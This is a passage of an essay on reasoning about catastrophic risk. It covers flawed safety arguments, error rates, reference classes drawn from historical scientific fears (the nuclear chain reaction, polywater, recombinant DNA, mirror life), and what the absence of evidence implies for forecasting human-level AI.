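Bates and Chadwick (2024), both of Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. The first paper to report the tritium reaction came out on the day of the test and estimated a cross section of about 50 millibarns, roughly a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had raised the estimate to 325 millibarns, close to today's 302.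 But when Los Alamos scientists recently simulated Bravo with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and the Livermore laboratory got a similar result with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick guess that the real cause may have been a poor description of how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme pressure, but they think nobody may ever fully understand it.

The planners also misjudged the fallout. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, notes that the United States had already exploded a large, dirty bomb on a coral reef in 1952, and that many planners believed it had produced very little fallout. It had produced a lot, but the wind carried it over open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on the islands.

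Bravo still shows that expert physicists can be wrong by a factor of two, even with lives at stake. It is weaker evidence about the ignition report, because the Bravo designers gave a best estimate, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger. A worst-case calculation can still hold despite errors that would invalidate a best estimate, but only if those errors are in quantities that somebody thought to overestimate.

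### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues start their estimate of P(not A) with retraction rates. Journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

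Ord and colleagues also looked at hospitals, where arithmetic mistakes can kill patients. Studies of drug administration found a median error rate of roughly 5%, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. People who assess catastrophic risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but they are unlikely to be better by many orders of magnitude. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

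Small error rates add up over a long argument. The strangelet analysis by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz takes about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year of running the collider. If each step has even a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3%. The possibility of a flaw would then add more risk than the stated bound unless P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, was below about 7 in 10 million.

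Newer figures make the error rate harder to estimate. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* found that journals had retracted 0.043% of urology papers from 2014 to 2024. *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction* reports a rate of 0.47% for infertility research, eleven times as high. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published papers about AI and flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24–36% of them, depending on the venue. Many of those mistakes would not change a paper's main conclusion.

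These rates differ by a factor of several thousand, and a forecaster who wants P(not A) for a collider report must decide which one applies. The report fits several classes, since it is a scientific paper, a long chain of calculations, and the work of specialists who knew the public was watching. So the reference class problem affects even arguments from physics, because we need a class of past arguments to judge how far to trust a new one.

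*Advancing Certainty* (2010), by the LessWrong user komponisto, objects to using past failures in this way. Komponisto argues that doubt about a model needs reasons, just as belief in it does, and that "science has been wrong before" is a poor reason. On this view, if scientists learn why Kelvin was wrong and stop making his mistake, he no longer belongs in the reference class for their predictions. Alexander replied that the right class is past scientists who knew their predecessors' mistakes and planned not to repeat them, and that this class might have included Kelvin.

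The histories of Kelvin and Bravo support Alexander's view. In both cases later scientists looked for the mistake, and the explanation that became standard was wrong. A bomb designer who drew the usual lesson from Bravo would have paid more attention to lithium-7 and might have left the real error in place. But komponisto is right that P(not A) needs evidence. A reader who distrusts a calculation should be able to say which past arguments it resembles or which step looks weak.

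### What a second argument adds

Any argument that an experiment is safe might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that the whole case fails. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is one in a million. They praise Giddings and Mangano for building the case about black holes in three layers, each of which serves as a backup if the one before it fails.

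Agreement between arguments can still mislead. Kelvin also estimated the age of the Sun, from the energy that gravity released as the Sun formed, and got at most 100 million years. This matched his figure for the Earth and made him more confident in both. Both were far too low, the Earth's because its interior flows and the Sun's because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet.

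Reviewers may also miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems to review. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. In each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A reviewer who checks only what is on the page will also miss a physical process that the author never considered, although that is a different kind of omission.

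### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues then asked what the LHC's safety report would have to achieve. A disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. For society to accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the report was flawed and a disaster occurred, P(X | not A) × P(not A), would have to stay below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, which they considered very low, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

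Their arithmetic is right, but 0.15% may not be a bold assumption, because most flaws in a safety argument do not make the experiment dangerous. RHIC ran for five years on a safety case that overlooked observer selection, and when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimated risk was still tiny. A flaw can even remove the danger. As a reader commented under *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, if the theories that predict a collider could make black holes are nonsense, it probably won't make any.

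In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) separates established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and data about how often things happen, from "fictive" ones, which rest on untested assumptions. He thinks it would be folly to act on fictive probabilities, and P(X | not A) for a collider is surely one of them. But we can't avoid the number by refusing to estimate it, because anyone who takes the report's one in a billion at face value has in effect set the second term to zero, also without data.

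### Can the formula make anything look dangerous?

Suppose someone claims that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and physicists reply that this is impossible. If we assume a one in a thousand chance that their reply is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the world ends if it is, the risk from dropping the pencil is one in a million, the same as for the experiment at the start.

These numbers can't be right for every act somebody might name. If a million acts each had an independent one in a million chance of ending the world this year, the chance that at least one would end it would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For nearly all such acts, P(X | not A) must be far below one in a thousand.

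Ord and colleagues answer the pencil objection by pointing out that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world. Holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't work for a collider, because physicists had described particular objects that it might create if it were running but not if it were switched off.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) criticises a related habit in debates about the far future. He describes people who, when told that a claim lacks evidence, give it "just 1%" and rely on the enormous stakes to make its expected value large. His counterexample is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to endless Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such futures and most exclude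 one another, so they can't all have a probability of 1%. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of Thorstad's targets, replied that the 1% had only illustrated how expected value works, and that the carols were far less credible than the claim in dispute. Chappell may well be right about the carols, but that is a judgment about evidence, which we can't get from the expected value formula.

Anyone who uses the formula honestly therefore has to explain how a flaw in the argument could lead to the catastrophe, and accept the same P(X | not A) for other acts with equally good evidence behind them. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion probability from the first example rises to 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million.

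### When there is no safety argument

For AI there is no physical bound to trust or distrust. Setting P(A) to zero leaves

P(X) = P(X | not A)

Without an argument, conditioning on "not A" adds no information, so the right-hand side is the probability of catastrophe we were trying to find. We therefore need an estimate from elsewhere before we can use the formula to correct it.

A good safety argument reduces the effect of a bad guess about P(X | not A). Suppose a reader can only place this probability between 0.1% and 10%. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, that chance adds between one in a million and one in 10,000 to the risk. Without the argument, the risk is between 0.1% and 10%.

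An AI developer may have some other argument for safety, for example that a system is too weak to do serious damage or that it behaved well in tests. Alexander's essay gives a limit on how much such an argument can lower a risk estimate. If a forecaster is 99% sure that the argument is sound, it can lower the estimate by a factor of at most 100, however small the probability it implies. At 90%, which would be generous for many arguments about new AI systems, the limit is a factor of ten. An estimate that started at 5% could not fall below 0.5%, and the forecaster would still have to justify the 5%.

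A comment under *Advancing Certainty* suggests taking that starting figure from similar cases. In the commenter's example, someone calculates that a lottery ticket is a good buy but may have made a mistake. If the calculation is wrong, the ticket is probably worth about what tickets are usually worth, which the commenter calls the "reference-class prediction". We can estimate that value from millions of past tickets, but for AI the closest substitute may be earlier technologies that people feared before anyone could calculate the danger.

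## Past fears that theory permitted or could not settle

The Los Alamos physicists could calculate that the air would not burn. In four other cases, scientists feared something that no calculation could rule out: a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, a self-spreading form of water in 1969, bacteria with spliced DNA in the 1970s, and mirror-image bacteria today. The chain reaction turned out to be real. The self-spreading water did not exist, and the spliced bacteria were far less dangerous than people had feared. Nobody yet knows whether the fear of mirror-image bacteria is justified.

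### The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms were "the merest moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he was thinking it over on a walk when it occurred to him that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

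If every neutron produces two more, their number doubles with each generation. After 80 generations, one neutron has become 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The mass of uranium has to be large because neutrons escape through the surface of a small piece before they hit anything. Szilard had recently read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he understood that a chain reaction might make such bombs possible.

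Physics permitted a nuclear chain reaction, but nobody knew of an element that would sustain one. A biography quotes Rutherford as believing that "we are not likely ever to be able" to control atomic energy to any commercial value. He was making a forecast and had not derived a physical bound.

Szilard first suspected beryllium, because its nucleus seemed heavy enough to break apart and release a neutron. It seemed so only because the published mass of helium was wrong, an error Hans Bethe later corrected. Szilard also wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements in turn, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Szilard's first patent application, from the spring of 1934, had already mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up. Uranium was the right element, but he did not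 test it until five years later.

In 1938 Szilard spent two weeks on experiments with indium, which ruled it out too. He gave up, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, which it was keeping secret. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn had found that uranium nuclei split in two when they absorb a neutron. Szilard saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons.

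The only probability in the story comes from Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same thing independently. Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by remote he meant ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He was objecting to treating a ten percent chance of something so dangerous as negligible, not to the number itself. Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if a chain reaction were certain.

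They soon had evidence. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and put it in a block of beryllium, which then gave off slow neutrons. Any fast neutrons from a piece of uranium beside the block therefore had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia University and found fast neutrons in one afternoon.

Extra neutrons do not guarantee a chain reaction, since other material can absorb them. Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson thought uranium in water would work until George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons, and that using less water would make the uranium absorb more. Szilard then turned to graphite. Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* quotes a plaque in Chicago that dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942. This was nine years after Rutherford's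 speech, and for more than five of those years the evidence had seemed to favour Rutherford.

### Polywater, 1969 to 1973

In the 1960s Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow reported a dense, syrupy kind of water that formed inside very thin tubes. According to Time's *Unnatural Water*, researchers made it by putting fine glass capillaries in a bowl, pumping out the air, letting in water vapour and waiting two or three days. In 1969 the American chemist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues argued from its spectrum that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, and the substance became known as polywater.

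That October Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, wrote to the journal Nature. *The Curious History of Polywater* (2021) quotes his letter: "I regard the polymer as the most dangerous material on earth." He wanted laboratories to treat it like the deadliest virus until someone had shown it was safe. He feared that escaped polywater would convert ordinary water on contact and leave the Earth resembling Venus.

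Chemists had proposed several structures for polywater, but they could not derive from theory whether any was stable, let alone whether it would spread. An informal argument against Donahoe was that quartz and damp air are common in nature, so if a drop of polywater could convert an ocean, one would probably have done so already. This argument has the same form as the cosmic-ray argument and the same observer selection problem. Neither side gave a probability, though Lippincott told Time that he thought the danger was slight.

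The explanation that scientists eventually accepted had been around from the start. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, the researchers who brought the discovery to American scientists' attention had guessed that silicates were leaching out of the glass. They doubted it because Deryagin had also used quartz tubes, where leaching seemed unlikely. In September 1969, a month before Donahoe's letter, Physics Today reported that a leading chemical physicist also suspected silicates. But the spectra showed no sign of them, and amorphous substances are hard to detect that way.

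Deryagin himself ended the dispute in 1973, about four years after the fear began. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* reports that his group examined its samples with an electron probe, which identifies the elements in a tiny spot of material, and found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest ones. He agreed with his former opponents that these impurities, rather than a new form of water, explained everything.

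### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to about 1980

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into the gut bacterium E. coli. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, some colleagues were alarmed because SV40 caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in test tubes. They feared that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer.

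Biological theory permitted gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus to cause cancer in people, without making it likely. Bacteria do live in the gut, and the virus did cause tumours in animals. But nobody knew whether the viral genes would do anything inside a bacterium, or whether a laboratory strain could compete with the bacteria already living in the gut. Paul Berg dropped the experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists worldwide to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work. They acknowledged that their concern rested on potential dangers and that they had few data.

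In February 1975, participants at an international meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most work on recombinant DNA could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions included secure laboratories and strains of bacteria that grow poorly outside them. The organisers conceded that the risk estimates would be largely intuitive at first. They had no known frequency of harm to start from, and they adopted safety levels without agreeing on its probability.

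Some critics thought this was too permissive. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* reports the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's warning that altered organisms would escape and that, unlike with DDT, nobody could then stop their production. The philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do the research, so policy should lean towards caution. The dispute reached local politics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor warned that "a Frankenstein" could crawl out of a Harvard laboratory. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Harvard and MIT paused some of the work while a board of eight citizens studied it, and the city council then let it resume under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

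Meanwhile the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for experiments to test the risk. In the best known, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into E. coli and gave the living bacteria to mice. Although the virus readily infects mice, none became infected. The experiment was close to the accident that Berg's colleagues had feared, and it gave biologists direct evidence about five years after the moratorium. NIH substantially revised its rules in December 1978 and then relaxed them in steps.

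The mouse experiments dealt with accidents involving weakened laboratory bacteria. They could not rule out that someone would use the same techniques to make something dangerous on purpose.

### Mirror life, since 2024

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might be able to build one.

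*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists first warned against mirror organisms in 1992. The warning that got governments' attention came from 38 scientists in December 2024. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems rely on molecules that fit together by shape and would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. For example, immune cells normally cut a foreign protein into pieces and display them to other immune cells, but mirror proteins resist the cutting. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. A mirror bacterium could still feed on nutrients without handedness, which E. coli can already live on.

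"Confronting risks of mirror life" concludes that scientists "cannot rule out" mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It gives no probability. The authors say that most of them began as sceptics and that some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, because others could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out of a safe version.

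As of late 2026 nobody has made a mirror organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that catastrophic harm is plausible and that the capability is probably at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Ireland reports that no group is known to be working towards a mirror organism, but that laboratories have already built some of the parts, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

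Estimates of the harm from mirror organisms still differ widely. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, in a brief quoted by the United Nations University, call the risks "extraordinarily high". *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a preprint from May 2026, uses mathematical models of competing populations to argue that mirror organisms are "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely, because they could use less of the available food than their natural competitors.

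In July several of the scientists behind the 2024 warning replied in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They start from the condition that a bacterium spreads only if it reproduces faster than it dies. Suppose the natural bacteria in a pond reproduce and die at the same rate, 1 per day, so their numbers stay constant. A mirror bacterium finds less food, so it reproduces at 0.6 per day. If it also dies at a rate of 1 per day, it disappears. But if predators and viruses cause half of the natural deaths and can't attack the mirror bacterium, it dies at a rate of only 0.5 per day and spreads.

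Agashe and colleagues point out that the preprint's main models assume equal death rates for mirror and natural bacteria, and that the mirror bacteria can invade in its model with a predator that eats only natural bacteria. Their objection seems right. If so, the size of the danger depends on death rates that biologists could measure.

The immune system may also defend against mirror microbes better than the warning suggests. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies. It also says that mirror proteins would probably not trigger the immune responses that depend on cutting proteins up, and that surviving without those responses would be far from ideal.

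### Whether the cases form a reference class

The fears about chain reactions, polywater and recombinant DNA have been resolved, and one of the three proved well founded. A forecaster might therefore take one in three as the base rate for fears that theory can't settle, and apply it to AI. The table shows how that rate changes when the forecaster adds or drops one case.

| Cases counted | Well-founded fears | Rate |
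|---|---|---|
| The three closed cases | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Without the chain reaction | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Without polywater | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| With atmospheric ignition | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| With mirror life, if the warning is right | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| With mirror life, if it is wrong | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Most of these changes can be reasonably defended. One could argue that polywater doesn't belong in a list of technologies, because it was an error about what was in a tube. Atmospheric ignition belongs only if the class includes fears that physics later ruled out. Even if the three closed cases were a random sample, one success in three would give a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%.

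The result also depends on when one counts. On 21 December 1938, the day Szilard wrote to withdraw his patent, anyone compiling such a list would have counted the chain reaction as a false alarm. For recombinant DNA, the result depends on how broadly one words the fear. The fear that cancer genes would escape in gut bacteria did not come true, but the fear that people will use gene splicing to make a dangerous organism is still unresolved, and mirror life is arguably an instance of it.

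These cases also combine two questions: whether a technology will arrive and whether it will do harm. Szilard did not know whether a chain reaction was achievable, but he had little doubt about what a bomb would do. Recombinant DNA already existed when Berg's colleagues objected, so they were arguing only about harm. Polywater turned out not to exist, so the question of its harm became moot. A forecaster can therefore use only the chain reaction and polywater to judge whether AGI will arrive, and only the chain reaction and recombinant DNA to judge whether it would do harm. Each question has two closed cases, one where the answer was yes and one where it was no.

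### How fame distorts the list

These cases are on the list because people remember them, which makes them a poor sample of all the fears that scientists have had. Suppose that scientists have had 1,000 such fears and that ten were right, a true rate of 1%. Suppose also that people remember 90% of the fears that came true and 2% of the rest. A historian would then find nine well-founded fears and about 20 unfounded ones, and would put the rate at 31%. In general,

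apparent odds = true odds × (share of well-founded fears remembered ÷ share of unfounded fears remembered)

In this invented example the ratio in brackets is 45. Nobody knows the real one, so we can't correct the list for it.

Choosing famous cases can also overcount false alarms, if they are strange enough. The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* suggests that the media would probably have soon lost interest in polywater if Donahoe had not written his letter. Polywater would then be one of many laboratory errors that few people outside chemistry have heard of, and the rate in the table would be 50%. Secrecy hides other cases. The British government did not publish Szilard's patent until 1949, and without the bomb people would have had little reason to look it up.

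People usually compile examples to make a point. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the story as part of a case that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. It goes from the street crossing in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" in 1939, leaving out the years in which Szilard's candidates failed. A sceptic about AI could be just as selective by telling the polywater story instead.

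Some fears never enter the count because people act on them. If every laboratory heeds the warning about mirror bacteria, nobody will learn directly whether it was right. The closed cases therefore over-represent fears that people could test quickly and safely, and a fear of AI systems much more capable than today's may not be one of them.

### What settled the closed cases

Scientists settled these disputes by experiment rather than by counting earlier fears. Szilard and Zinn looked for neutrons, Deryagin's group put its samples under an electron probe, and NIH scientists gave bacteria to mice. A base rate could even have misled them. By January 1939 Szilard had investigated two promising elements and both had failed, but that would have been a poor reason to skip uranium. Fermi and Szilard took uranium seriously because fission fragments have more neutrons than nuclei of their size can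 hold.

A rough probability was still useful for deciding whether to run the experiment. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work before paying for it. At Fermi's ten percent, $2,000 was a very low price for finding out whether atomic bombs were possible, and it would have been low even at one percent.

All three tests were also much safer than the thing people feared. A small piece of uranium can't sustain a chain reaction, however many neutrons each fission releases, and polyoma is a mouse virus. By contrast, making a mirror bacterium, the obvious test, would create the thing people fear. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, instead suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients, which should be about as hard for them to live on as natural nutrients would be for a mirror bacterium. It also proposes measuring how far predators,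 rival microbes and immune responses depend on handedness. With those measurements, biologists could replace the invented values of 0.6 and 0.5 in the pond example without risking the escape of a mirror bacterium.

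## When the absence of a known limit is evidence

When biologists argued about spliced DNA, one side could point out that nobody had shown the new bacteria to be safe, and the other that nobody had shown them to be dangerous. Both would be using an argument from ignorance, which accepts a claim because there is no evidence against it, or rejects a claim because there is no evidence for it. Sensible people rely on such arguments every day, although logic textbooks have long listed them as a fallacy. For example, a doctor who sees no fracture on an X-ray tells the patient that the arm probably isn't broken.

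Some people argue that human-level AI is probably coming because no law of physics forbids it, while others argue that it probably isn't because nobody has shown how to build it. To judge either argument, we need to know when the absence of evidence is itself evidence.

### When missing evidence counts

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples have the same structure as inferences nobody objects to, and are merely weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question. On their account, a lack of evidence counts against a claim only if the evidence would probably have turned up were the claim true. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use the odds form of the rule:

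odds after = odds before × P(no evidence | claim true) ÷ P(no evidence | claim false)

The two probabilities on the right form a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation does not change the probability that the claim is true.

Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see. We would fail to see it whether or not it was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and not seeing it isn't evidence either way. We disbelieve in the teapot anyway, because we were nearly certain from the start that nobody had put one there.

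Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, contrast such cases with tests of whether a drug is toxic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, and that nothing else causes this damage. If the drug is toxic, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one case. If the trial produces none, the probability that the drug is toxic falls from 10% to about 0.5%. A trial with 100 patients has less than a 10% chance of producing a case even if the drug is toxic, so a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.1%. After a clean result in either trial, the manufacturer can truthfully say that it found no evidence of harm.

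Somebody also has to have looked for a limit. If nobody examined the patients' livers, a lack of reported liver damage is no evidence that a drug doesn't cause it. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) makes this point about side effects in general. Looking isn't always enough, though. Clean snow around a cabin normally suggests that no bear has come by, but in Stephens's example it doesn't if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there.

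It also matters who fails to produce the evidence. Young and colleagues told people about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax policy had made the country richer. People took the silence as a sign that it hadn't. The inference was stronger when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, and when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal. Similarly, the lack of a sound proof that AI can't match people is slightly more informative because some capable critics of AI would love to publish one.

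Some arguments from ignorance have little to do with probability. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that they can be sound even when we couldn't expect to know that a claim was true. The presumption of innocence seems to work like this, since a court that acquits for lack of proof follows a rule about who has to prove what. "Nobody has shown that this AI system is safe, so don't release it" is a similar rule and may be a good one, but it doesn't give the probability that the system is dangerous.

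### Searching for a limit on AI

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that some limit permanently blocks human-level AI. Researchers search for one and find nothing. If the search had an even chance of finding a real limit, and never reports one that doesn't exist, the new probability is

P(limit | none found) = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If it had only a 5% chance of finding a real limit, the probability hardly moves:

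P(limit | none found) = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

Whether the absence of a known limit is evidence that none exists depends on the kind of limit. Physicists have tested their theories of energy, heat and the speed of signals for a century or more, and engineers run into the limits these theories set whenever they design a chip. If one of those limits ruled out human-level AI, somebody would probably have noticed. Nobody has a comparable theory of what learning machines can achieve, so a limit on that could easily have escaped notice.

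To see how much this matters, suppose the 20% is made up of 5 points for a limit from known physics, which a search would find 90% of the time, and 15 points for a limit on learning, which it would find 10% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the first falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the second only from 15% to 14.4%. The total is still about 15%, and nearly all of it is for limits that we don't know how to look for. These inputs are invented, but I expect any reasonable set to give a similar pattern.

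### Why "possible" gives no date

A forecaster who puts the chance of a limit at 11% thinks there is an 89% chance that human-level AI is possible. To forecast arrival by 2036, they also need an annual rate, the chance that somebody succeeds in a given year if success is possible. The table gives the chance of arrival from 2027 through 2036 for three rates.

| Yearly chance, if AI is possible | Chance of arrival by the end of 2036 |
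|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 58% |

All three rates are consistent with "89% possible", but the answers they give differ by a factor of about 650. Raising 89% to certainty would only move the middle figure from 8.5% to 9.6%. None of these numbers measures harm, which needs separate evidence.

In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) seems at first to offer a way around this. He calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. He argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve any possible task. If an obstacle would defeat them whatever they learned, a statement of that obstacle would express a law of nature, and the task would be impossible. He calls any other obstacle "parochial", meaning a shortage of knowledge or wealth.

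*Fallible Pieces' David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* complains that this looks like a tautology, since it amounts to saying that we can solve a problem if we know how. The complaint seems fair, because the conclusion follows from how Deutsch defines "possible", so we can't use it to determine whether a particular machine is possible. His laws of nature also include undiscovered ones, and a forecaster can only check the known ones.

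Deutsch doesn't use the argument to predict dates. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he discusses President Kennedy's 1962 promise to send people to the Moon. He writes that rational people could expect the mission to succeed, but that this was "not a judgement of probability", because success depended on solving problems that nobody knew about yet. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that AGI must be possible and that the field had made no progress in six decades. He thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, but didn't say when anyone would have it.

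The opposite inference, that AGI is unlikely because nobody has shown how to build it, fails for a similar reason. Kennedy said the Moon rocket would need metal alloys that nobody had invented, and astronauts landed seven years later. Szilard gave up on the chain reaction four years before the first one ran. People often don't know how to build a technology ten years before it arrives, so their ignorance is only weak evidence that it is fifty years away rather than ten.

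Over a shorter period, the same ignorance is much better evidence. If a working AGI were going to appear next month, its builders would almost certainly already know how to make it. A forecaster can therefore use the lack of a known method to rule out very early dates, provided the builders would have told others that they had one.

### Acting on a mere possibility

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines how people argue about technologies when they have no probabilities to go on. Its example is nanotechnology, which critics feared would produce self-replicating machines that replaced the human race, and which enthusiasts hoped would cure cancer. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that moves straight from "this can lead to that" to a decision.

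Such an argument can be enough. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Hansson thinks the visitor should listen, even though he has no reason to believe it is loaded. Hansson is right, but perhaps because everybody knows that people have shot themselves with guns they thought were empty, and because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. We have no such record for an unprecedented technology, and we may lose a lot by giving it up.

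Anyone can think up a possible disaster for almost any action, as with the dropped pencil, so Hansson offers two tests for which ones to take seriously. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is just as plausible and at least as important. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The second is to ask whether the effect is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful invention, so this is not a special reason to avoid it.

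The general claim that AI could cause human extinction may fail Hansson's first test, because AI could also prevent extinction, for example by helping to stop a pandemic. The second test doesn't defeat the more specific argument that people would be unable to switch off systems that plan better than they do, since few other technologies make plans. The first test might still defeat it, depending on how the possibility that AI causes extinction compares with the possibility that it prevents it, and people who disagree about that will soon be arguing about probabilities again. Hansson's tests are good for removing weak arguments, but not for ranking those that remain.

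### Why ignorance does not mean even odds

When a forecaster knows of no limit and no rate, the probability they get from the principle of indifference depends on how they list the possibilities. The principle assigns equal probabilities to a set of possibilities when we have no reason to favour one of them, so it gives 50–50 if the forecaster lists just two.

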